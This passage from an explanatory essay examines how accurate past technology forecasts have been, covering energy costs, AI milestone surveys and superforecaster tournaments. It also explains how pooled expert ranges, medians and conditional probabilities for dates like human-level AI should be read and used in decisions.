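Kott and Perconti's much higher score comes from a more forgiving method. They took their statements from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and a tested prototype anywhere in the world was enough, even if no army had adopted it. The scientists worked for the institution whose technologies they were judging, which may have made them generous. But the paper came out in July 2018, so the score may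 leave out technologies that arrived just before the deadline.

The 14% and 76% figures can't be directly compared to judge army writers against other forecasters, because Fye and colleagues asked when a technology arrived, while Kott and Perconti asked whether it had arrived by 2020. Fye and colleagues also found that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when, and that statistical methods predict the date better than experts do.

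### What did the forecaster mean?

Old forecasts are often so vague that judges must work out what the forecaster meant before they can score them. One of the military statements was that a combat aircraft would use tilt-rotors, which swivel so that it can take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. Six judges gave it half credit and one gave it none. Tilt-rotor aircraft had been carrying American troops for a decade by then, so the judges presumably doubted that a troop carrier counted as a combat aircraft.

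Albright's eight judges also differed greatly in how many of the hundred innovations they thought had occurred. They agreed most about plain statements, such as the one on satellite broadcasts, and least about items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which a new exercise video could arguably satisfy.

Researchers also shape the result when they prepare the statements. Kott and Perconti discarded those too vague to assess, such as a "growing role of information". They also turned conditional statements, in which a technology was possible if research went well, into claims that it would be available, which is unfair to forecasters who were careful about the conditions. They then reported three scores from the same judgements. The statements averaged 76%, while 81% were at least half right and 89% pointed to a promising direction for research. The standard for the last score is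 so lenient that we can learn little from it about dates.

None of these studies systematically counted the technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps their most serious limitation, since a list of forecasts can score 100% and still miss the most important invention of the period. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, looked for better evaluations of long-range forecasts, but all the systematic ones it found, including the three most recent in the table, shared many such problems.

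Even so, the studies agree that forecasts about computing and information technologies were more accurate than others. About 80% of the forecasts Albright assessed on computers and communication were right, against fewer than half in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's study, accuracy averaged 87% for military technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 65% for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest. Albright suggested that the steady fall in the cost of computing was already visible in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

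The subject of a forecast seems to have affected its accuracy more than the forecaster's specialist knowledge did. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific field.

### When experts were too cautious

Energy is the clearest case of experts underestimating progress. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the 2019 costs of six technologies with forecasts made up to ten years earlier. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six as nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For five of them, the median forecasts were higher than the actual cost.

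A cost forecast implies a date when a product will reach a given price. If experts expect the price to fall by 5% a year and it falls by 10%, it will halve in about 6.6 years instead of the 13.5 they expected.

Meng and colleagues compared the experts with simple models that extend past trends. One, Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever installed doubles. If that percentage is 20, three doublings bring the cost down to 51% of where it started. The models came closer than the experts, but they also underestimated how far costs would fall for almost every technology. Experts' caution about their reputations therefore can't fully explain the error, because the formulas erred in the same direction. Meng and colleagues think new policies and market forces across the energy sector made costs fall faster than the historical trend.

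Concern for their reputations may partly explain why experts were too cautious about falling solar costs. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Quartz adds that adoption of renewable energy has lagged behind. An expert in 2010 could have been too pessimistic about the price of solar panels and too optimistic about how soon they would replace coal.

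The six technologies are also not independent tests, because the same climate policies helped several of them at once and the study covers only one period. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* leaves open whether costs will keep coming in below the forecasts.

### How often do experts' ranges contain the answer?

An expert who is wrong about the most likely cost can still be well calibrated if her range is wide enough. Meng and colleagues compared experts' and models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. The experts' ranges contained the 2019 cost much less often than the models' did.

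Between 2014 and 2019, the average cost of electricity from onshore wind fell by 28–36%, which was outside the range that wind specialists had typically forecast in a 2015 survey. Their forecasts included a low-cost scenario, which they thought had only a 10% chance of being beaten, and the actual fall was larger than the median forecast even for that scenario. Specialists who gave wider ranges also tended to make more accurate forecasts.

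The problem extends beyond energy. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that reviews of past technology forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside their ranges. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* reports a similar result for experts on the pandemic. They gave ranges for deaths and infections that they expected to be right 75% of the time, but fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside. Laypeople's ranges were worse, even among people who were good with numbers.

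*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* mentions meteorologists and bridge players as examples of good calibration. Both find out within hours or days whether they were right, and then try again. Someone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI may get at most one result in a career.

The way researchers ask for a range also affects how wide it is. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini) combined 16 studies of energy costs, covering 169 experts, and found that experts gave wider ranges in person than online or by post. An interviewer can ask what would have to happen for the cost to be twice as high, but web forms, which all the large AI surveys use, usually don't include such questions.

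Experts may also know more than they express in their numerical forecasts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much it must be customised for each site, and researchers then use data on older technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. When its inventors tested the method on solar and wind power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with the real ones. This isn't proof of good calibration, because it is easier for two ranges to overlap than for one range to contain a single true value, but it suggests that engineers are better at describing a technology than at predicting its cost ten years ahead.

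### AI researchers' milestones

Some of the dates that AI Impacts' respondents gave for specific tasks have now passed. The table lists six tasks from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, with the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance that AI could do each one.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | the program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, outside the tournament |
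| beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players in 2019, but did not show that it could reliably beat the very best |
| fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | no robot had managed it by 2023 |
| write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | language models could do it by about 2023 |
| match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, claimed this in 2025 |
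| routinely prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | in dispute in 2026 |

The four forecasts that have come due have a mixed record. Researchers were about right on poker. Their forecast for essays was about three years too late, and their forecast for laundry was too early. Whether they were right on StarCraft depends on how strictly one reads "the best players".

The forecasts were much too late on mathematics. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. Some doubt is reasonable because the company graded the answers itself and the problems were already public, but the forecast date was still 24 years away.

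In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The company warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the others could contain errors. The survey's task requires a machine to choose its own theorems and routinely prove publishable ones, and journals haven't had time to judge these manuscripts. Even if mathematicians don't agree until 2030 that machines can do the task, the 2016 forecast of 2059 would be 29 years too late. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey had already seen ChatGPT, but they put the same task 22 years away, in about 2045, which would be 15 years too late.

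These misses were scored early, when forecasts can be shown to be too late but not too early. In 2026, a forecast of 2050 can be proved wrong only if the task has already been done. If the task instead takes until 2090, nobody will know for decades that the forecast was wrong. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19, and neither forecast can yet be shown to be too early. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

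A less biased check would use the 20 of 32 tasks that the 2016 respondents expected within ten years, since all of those were due by the middle of 2026. If the respondents' median dates were neither too early nor too late, about half of these tasks should have arrived before their dates and the rest after.

Even that count would involve a lot of judgement. In the 2023 survey, a task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Perhaps a leading laboratory could have built a fast laundry-folding robot by 2022 if it had spent enough money, but nobody can observe that, so the scorer has to guess.

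### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 80 specialists in AI and other fields competed with 89 superforecasters. It later reviewed the questions that had come due by mid-2025. Four concerned AI, and the table shows the average chance each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one.

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
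|---|---|---|
| score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts on every question. The experts were more accurate here despite their stake in AI, which counts against treating superforecasters as the unbiased standard and attributing any earlier expert date to wishful thinking.

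Across all subjects in the tournament, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, so experts are not necessarily better forecasters. Both groups also overestimated progress in some climate technologies, including hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The four AI surprises are closely related, because a model that reasons better will improve on several tests at once, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be.

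Recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on the institute's newer AI panel is also substantially underestimating progress, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). It is again premature to score any forecasts that aren't due yet, but the apparent error is in the same direction as in the tournament, where all four questions had come due.

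### Why benchmarks don't settle the date of human-level AI

Even if experts have underestimated progress on tests, their dates for HLMI can't reliably be moved earlier by the same proportion, because the adjustment depends on which task is used. Respondents to the 2016 survey put the Putnam contest about 34 years away, and DeepSeek claimed that milestone after 9.5 years. Shortening their 45-year wait for HLMI by the same ratio would move it from 2061 to about 2029. But they also put laundry folding 5.6 years away, and it had not arrived after more than seven. Lengthening the wait for HLMI by that ratio would move it to about 2075 at the earliest.

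The date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depends on the tasks that take longest to automate, but benchmarks mostly cover work that can be done on a screen and marked quickly, which is also the easiest kind for AI companies to train on. A model's score on such a test can rise from 20% to 95% without any progress on physical tasks such as wiring a house.

Experts may also have been wrong about the tests in ways that don't affect their view of HLMI. Someone might have predicted too late a date for a model to win a mathematics medal because she thought winning required general intelligence. When the model wins, she could decide that human-level AI is near, or that the medal was easier for a machine than she had thought. Both conclusions are reasonable, and she can't tell from the result which is correct. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship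 with their beliefs about long-term risks.

The errors still matter for forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). An expert who predicted a late date for HLMI because she thought machines were decades away from serious mathematics can no longer rely on that argument, and should move the date earlier or find another reason for it.

### Which forecasts were early, and which were late?

Experts have most often been too early about technologies that need new biology, heavy construction or a change in how people live. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) found that the 1967 forecasts overestimated progress in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles. We don't mine the oceans or live under them. Automated grocery shops were possible by 1998, but customers didn't want them. Electronics was the one large area where extending the trends of the 1960s would have underestimated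 progress.

Forecasts that predicted too late a date are mostly for mass-produced goods, such as solar panels, and for AI tasks that need only a computer. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many forecasts for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

Forecasts in a field don't always err in the same direction. RAND's 1964 panel expected a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test about thirty years too early, while the dates AI researchers gave in 2016 for AI doing university mathematics were decades too late. Someone who had concluded from the 1964 forecast that AI experts are always too optimistic would have moved the 2016 dates later, making them less accurate.

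So the evidence doesn't support the general claim that experts are too optimistic about dates. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts overestimated the time to an event as often as they underestimated it. Their count may understate optimism if it leaves out events that never happened, since those have no date to compare with the forecast. But the scoring rules used by Albright and by Kott and Perconti hide most cases in which experts were too cautious, because they give a forecast full credit even when the technology arrives decades early.

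There is stronger evidence that forecasters are overconfident than that they are optimistic. Kahn and Wiener were too confident about technologies that came late or not at all, and the wind specialists were too confident that costs would fall slowly.

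## What does a wide range of dates mean?

A wide range of dates, such as "Experts expect it between 2035 and 2090", could describe how unsure each expert is (within-expert uncertainty), how far apart their best guesses are (between-expert disagreement), or a mix of the two. Experts' ranges have so often missed the outcome that a wide one can seem careful, but whether it is depends on which of these it measures.

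*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports all three for one question, the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2030. Participants gave a middle estimate, a low one they thought had a 25% chance of being too high, and a high one they thought had a 25% chance of being too low. Every range in the table covers the middle half.

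| Who answered | Median estimate | Typical person's own range | Range of people's middle estimates | Pooled range | Share of pooled spread due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| experts | 20% | 8–35% | 10–40% | 7–46% | 47% |
| superforecasters | 8% | 4–20% | 3–25% | 3–25% | 48% |
| general public | 12% | 5–20% | 5–29% | 4–31% | 66% |

A newspaper could accurately report any of the three expert ranges. But 10–40% leaves out each expert's own uncertainty, and 8–35% leaves out the disagreement between experts. Across all the questions on which Murphy and colleagues collected ranges, disagreement accounted for 51% of the spread in experts' forecasts and individual uncertainty for 49%. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%.

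Disagreement among forecasters can't be used to measure each forecaster's own uncertainty, or vice versa. Economists could all predict 2% growth while each thinks anything from 0 to 4% is possible. For this reason, Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, measured disagreement and uncertainty separately among forecasters of the European economy.

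Readers also need to know how much probability a range covers. The ten-year Metaculus range for the first baby from laboratory-grown eggs or sperm covers the middle 50% of the probability, so the forecasters gave even odds that the birth would fall outside it. On a bell-shaped curve, a 10–90% range is 1.9 times as wide as the middle 50%.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts produces its survey dates by fitting a curve to each respondent's three points and then averaging the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and tested both steps.

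The first step distorts some people's answers. AI Impacts used a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers, which can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. In the worst cases, it matched two points and badly missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years. The fitted curve raised this to 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

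Adamczewski replaced these with curves that pass through all three points, and the pooled result barely changed, perhaps because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

The second step matters much more. AI Impacts takes the mean of the probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski prefers the median. He also combines the answers about HLMI (every task) with those about FAOL (every occupation). He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is earlier. A single combined figure would stop writers from choosing the date they like.

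| Version of the 2023 forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| both combined, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL median here is six years earlier than the published 2116 because it comes from Adamczewski's own rerun of the method.

The combined forecast has the narrowest range, 55 years from the 20% date to the 80% date, compared with 79 for HLMI alone. But the experts behind it disagree more, because it includes the much later FAOL answers. The range is narrower because the median isn't affected by how extreme the outlying answers are. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean.

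He is much more confident that any graph should show how far the experts differ. The middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Answers on FAOL by 2080 or 2100 form one cluster near zero and another near certainty, so an average near the middle would be close to hardly any expert's answer.

The shaded band around the average curve in the original graphs is a 95% confidence interval. It estimates how far the average might move if AI Impacts surveyed a different sample, but it is easy to mistake for the spread of individual forecasts. Quadrupling the number of respondents roughly halves the band's width, even if they disagree as much as before. Grace and colleagues warn that the band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because opinions had converged. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough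 to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

Fixed-year and fixed-probability questions produce different dates, so some of the spread between respondents isn't disagreement. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

### Two groups and one median

Suppose half the experts on a technology give a median estimate of about 10 years until it arrives, with a 10–90% range of 5 to 20 years. The other half give a median of 60 years, with a range of 30 to 120. Both ranges run from half to twice the median. Each expert's probability distribution is lognormal, a bell curve on a logarithmic time scale. An analyst then averages the two groups' distributions with equal weight.

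| | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Chance within 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first group | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 95% |
| second group | 30 years | 60 years | 120 years | 5% |
| pool | 6 years | 24 years | 95 years | 50% |

The pooled forecast of a 50% chance within 24 years isn't the view of anyone in either group. It averages the forecasts of people who are nearly sure the technology will exist by then and people who are nearly sure it won't. Both groups give only an 8% chance that it will arrive between 20 and 30 years from now, so a headline saying "experts expect it in 24 years" would misrepresent both groups.

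The law of total variance separates the two sources of spread:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

On a logarithmic scale, each expert's standard deviation is ln 2 ÷ 1.28, or 0.54, so the average variance is 0.29. The groups' means, ln 10 and ln 60, each lie 0.90 from their midpoint, so the variance between them is 0.80. Disagreement therefore makes up 0.80 of the total variance of 1.10, or about 73%.

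Two fields could publish almost the same wide range of dates for different reasons. In one, the experts are divided between a group that expects the technology in 5–20 years and a group that expects it in 30–120. Evidence about which group was right would narrow the range to that group's. In the other field, the experts all give a median of 24 years and a range of 6 to 94, so none of the width comes from disagreement. Listening to more experts there would add nothing, and only new facts about the technology could narrow the range.

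The 73% figure for disagreement depends on using a logarithmic scale. On a scale of years, the second group's own uncertainty is much larger than the first group's, and disagreement accounts for only about half of the total. The logarithmic scale usually suits dates better, because an error of five years matters more in a 10-year forecast than in a 60-year one. But percentages like this are hard to compare between studies that use different scales.

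The pooling method matters even more when a field is divided. If 51 of 100 experts belong to a group that puts the date 10 years away, and the other 49 to a group that puts it 60 years away, the median of their probabilities matches the first group's curve exactly, and the published date is 10 years away. If two experts move from the first group to the second, the published date jumps to 60 years. With the mean, the same switch would move the date only from about 23 years to about 26.

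Equal weighting is also a choice, and the pooled median depends heavily on the weights. A reader who thinks the first group is three times as likely to be right would get a pooled median of about 13 years instead of 24. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that lasting disagreement among informed people should leave everyone with a broad range, because anyone who adopts a narrow one must think it very unlikely that the other side sees things more clearly. This is a good argument against simply adopting the 5–20 range, but it doesn't settle how much weight each side deserves.

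### A median with a condition attached

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the panel's median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
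|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. If the chance rises in a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures, that happens in about 2057, seven years after the date in the headline.

The gap between the conditional and overall medians grows quickly with doubt. If the panel had given only a 50% chance of arrival before 2100, its overall median would be 2100, even with the same conditional median of 2050. Suppose someone gives a technology a 10% chance of ever arriving, and only if an experiment due to finish in 2032 succeeds. Their conditional median would be about 2032, and a reader who missed the condition would think they expected the technology by then, when they actually think it will probably never arrive.

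### "Never" and very long waits

Some experts don't think the technology will ever arrive. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and treated any wait of more than 5,000 years as "never". They discarded these answers because they couldn't analyse them numerically. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer about AI that could do 99% of the tasks humans are paid for.

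Suppose those 15 saw no chance of it. If the analysts had kept them and averaged everyone's probabilities, the pooled curve would never have risen above 149 ÷ 164, or 91%. It would have reached 50% when the other 149 people's average reached 55%, which is only a little later, but it would not have reached 90% until their average reached 99%. Leaving out a few people who say "never" therefore changes the late end of the range much more than the median.

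A few enormous answers can pull the mean forecast far above the median. One answer of "a million years" adds 1,000 years to the mean of a thousand answers. In the raw answers Adamczewski reports for the fixed-probability question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000.

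AI Impacts averages probabilities instead of years, which limits the effect of extreme answers because nobody can give a probability below 0%. The late end of the curve is still unreliable. The FAOL curve reaches 80% only in 2843 because a sizeable minority of respondents gives full automation little chance for centuries, so it would be a mistake to treat that date as a considered forecast about the twenty-ninth century.

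### Do incentives change the width?

A wide range of dates can protect an expert's reputation, because someone who says "between 2030 and 2080" is hard to embarrass. Words without numbers are safer still. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) observes that giving a famine a 12% chance invites accusations of overconfidence, while calling it "pretty unlikely" is easy to defend. Lewis would prefer forecasters to give the precise figure and explain separately how firmly they hold it.

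Listeners, however, prefer precise estimates. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes an experiment in which people compared two estimates, 140–150 and 50–300, of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. 90% of them preferred the narrower estimate, even though they knew the correct answer was 159.

Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can appreciate a precise estimate at once but can't judge its accuracy until the answer is known. For a technology forecast, that could take decades. An expert who says "2032 to 2035" sounds well informed today and may have retired by the time anyone can check the forecast.

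The same paper tested how people set ranges themselves. Students answered 42 factual questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure contained the answer. Only 43% of the ranges did. The typical student would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Other students answered the same questions as if a friend had asked them in conversation, and their ranges were about as wide. The first group apparently paid little attention to the 95% target.

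Yaniv and Foster suggest that people use the width of a range to show roughly how large an error to expect. On average, the midpoint of a 95% range missed the answer by about the width of the range. If experts do the same with dates, "10 to 15 years" means something like "12 years, give or take 5", and readers should not expect the range to contain the true date nine times in ten.

A blog post written with the philosopher Mandelkern similarly concludes that narrow ranges need not show overconfidence, because people who want to be informative may give a narrower range than they would bet on. Even if the forecaster isn't overconfident, the reader still receives a range that is too narrow.

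People may be most tempted to answer too precisely when they know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that such people often gave more precise answers than they were confident in, because any answer they felt sure of would have been too vague to be useful. Some chose "don't know" instead when it was an option. Few people know much about when HLMI will arrive, so a survey that requires a year may get answers more precise than the respondents' confidence justifies.

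These experiments used general-knowledge questions, and the participants had no career at stake. An expert with a reputation to protect might widen the range instead. If scientists gave narrower ranges in public than anonymously, that would suggest they were trying to please listeners, while wider public ranges would suggest they were protecting their reputations.

Earlier dates can also make one group of experts look more certain than another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences. They measured uncertainty as the number of years between the 10% and 90% dates. By that measure, the first group in the example above is far more certain than the second (15 years against 90), although both ranges run from half the median to twice the median. The earlier dates given at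 the human-level AI conference could therefore explain much of that group's apparent confidence.

### Why nobody can score "5 to 15 years"

The Hinxton Group gave no probability for its range of 5 to 15 years. Without one, readers can't tell from the outcomes of such forecasts whether the forecasters were overconfident. Suppose ten groups make forecasts like this and five come true. The groups are perfectly calibrated if they meant that each range had a 50% chance of being right, but badly overconfident if they meant 90%.

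A common rule for scoring ranges can be applied only if we know how much probability the range is meant to hold. The score is the width of the range in years plus a penalty for each year by which the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. The penalty is 10 points a year for a range meant to hold 80% of the probability and 4 points a year for one meant to hold 50%. With these penalties, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the range they really believe.

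The Hinxton range was 10 years wide and has missed by at least three years. It would score at least 10 + 10 × 3 = 40 as an 80% range, and at least 10 + 4 × 3 = 22 as a 50% range. We can't tell which score applies without knowing what probability the group meant the range to cover.

Without that probability, readers also can't tell how the group divided the rest between earlier and later dates. Some members may have feared a delay of decades, while others thought success might come within three years. A patient aged 35 in 2008 would have wanted to know how likely each outcome was.

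Giving two points on the probability curve solves most of this problem. Adamczewski suggests summarising the AI survey as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This takes no more space than a median and a vague warning about uncertainty, and people can score it later.

### A wide range is not ignorance

Experts can know something about when a technology will arrive even when the range is 6 to 95 years. The pooled forecast in the example gives less than a 0.1% chance that it arrives within two years and less than a 1% chance that it takes more than 200. Someone who knew nothing about the technology couldn't justify either figure. If most of the width comes from disagreement, one of the groups may even know the date fairly well, though an outsider can't tell which.

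According to Ord's essay for Forethought, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thinks AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is most likely to arrive in 2028, with a median of 2030 and a 10–90% range from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker would understand this forecast better as "no idea when it will happen" than as "four years", which most people would hear as three to five. He concedes that "no idea" understates how informative the forecast is.

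A forecast with a wide range of dates can still be quite informative. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance that the AI he is forecasting arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. These probabilities are definite enough to bet on, and a government that accepted them would plan differently from one that had no idea when the AI would arrive.

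Wide ranges can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. Ord gives about a 20% chance that AI will transform the world within five years, and his median is 2038. One newspaper could accurately report that he thinks transformative AI may be less than five years away, and another, just as accurately, that he thinks it is probably more than a decade away.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecast and finds none especially reliable, so it concludes that they neither confirm nor rule out an early arrival of AGI. That uncertainty counts against any plan that works only if AGI arrives late.

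### Does uncertainty justify waiting?

Officials who hear that experts are unsure may decide to wait until the experts agree. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from August 2026, lists among the common errors treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Ord compares the officials' situation to that of a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts consider a quiet year credible, even likely, but the mayor can't plan as if it were certain.

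Waiting makes sense when useful information will arrive soon and the delay does little harm. A fertility regulator could reasonably wait a year for the results of a monkey experiment if its rules take two years to write and a human birth using the same technique is very unlikely within five. Ord thinks AI is different because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are imminent. This is a judgement about AI that doesn't follow from the width of the range.

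Suppose the regulator can spend £1 million now on safety monitoring for babies from laboratory-grown eggs. If the first births come within ten years, the monitoring will prevent £20 million of harm. If they come later, the money is wasted, because the regulator would have to start again. The spending is worthwhile if

probability of arrival within ten years > £1 million ÷ £20 million = 5%

The median doesn't appear in this calculation. The table shows three forecasts the regulator might receive.

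| Forecast | Median | 10–90% range | Chance within ten years | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one confident expert | 24 years | 18–33 years | 0.01% | about £2,000 |
| the two groups, pooled | 24 years | 6–95 years | 25% | £5 million |
| one very unsure expert | 40 years | 8–200 years | 13% | £2.7 million |

The first two forecasts have the same median, but only the second justifies spending the money now. The third also justifies it, even though its median is much later than the first's. A regulator who asked only for the median would wrongly conclude that the first forecast gives more reason to spend now than the third.

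The regulator doesn't have to decide which of the two groups is right. The first group gives a 50% chance within ten years and the second almost none, so a 10% chance that the first group is right is enough to justify the cost. The decision would also stay the same if wishful thinking had doubled the first group's probability from 25% to 50%, because the corrected pooled probability would still be about 12%.

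For a slow project, the useful figure is the chance that the technology arrives before the work has an effect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have one. With a 20% chance of transformative AI in that time, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so he thinks it can still be worth writing. His own 10–90% range starts only three years from now. He would have given up on the book if he had planned around that early date, and ignored the risk if he had planned around the median.

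A commenter on *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum draws a different conclusion from the same wide range. The commenter expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, but thinks work aimed at late arrival would be less useful if AI comes early. If so, most people should prepare for the early dates even if they consider them unlikely.

That probably holds for the regulator's safety monitoring if the equipment and staff would still be useful twenty years later. It is less convincing for rules written around the companies and politicians of 2026, since Ord expects much of that world to have changed by 2035.
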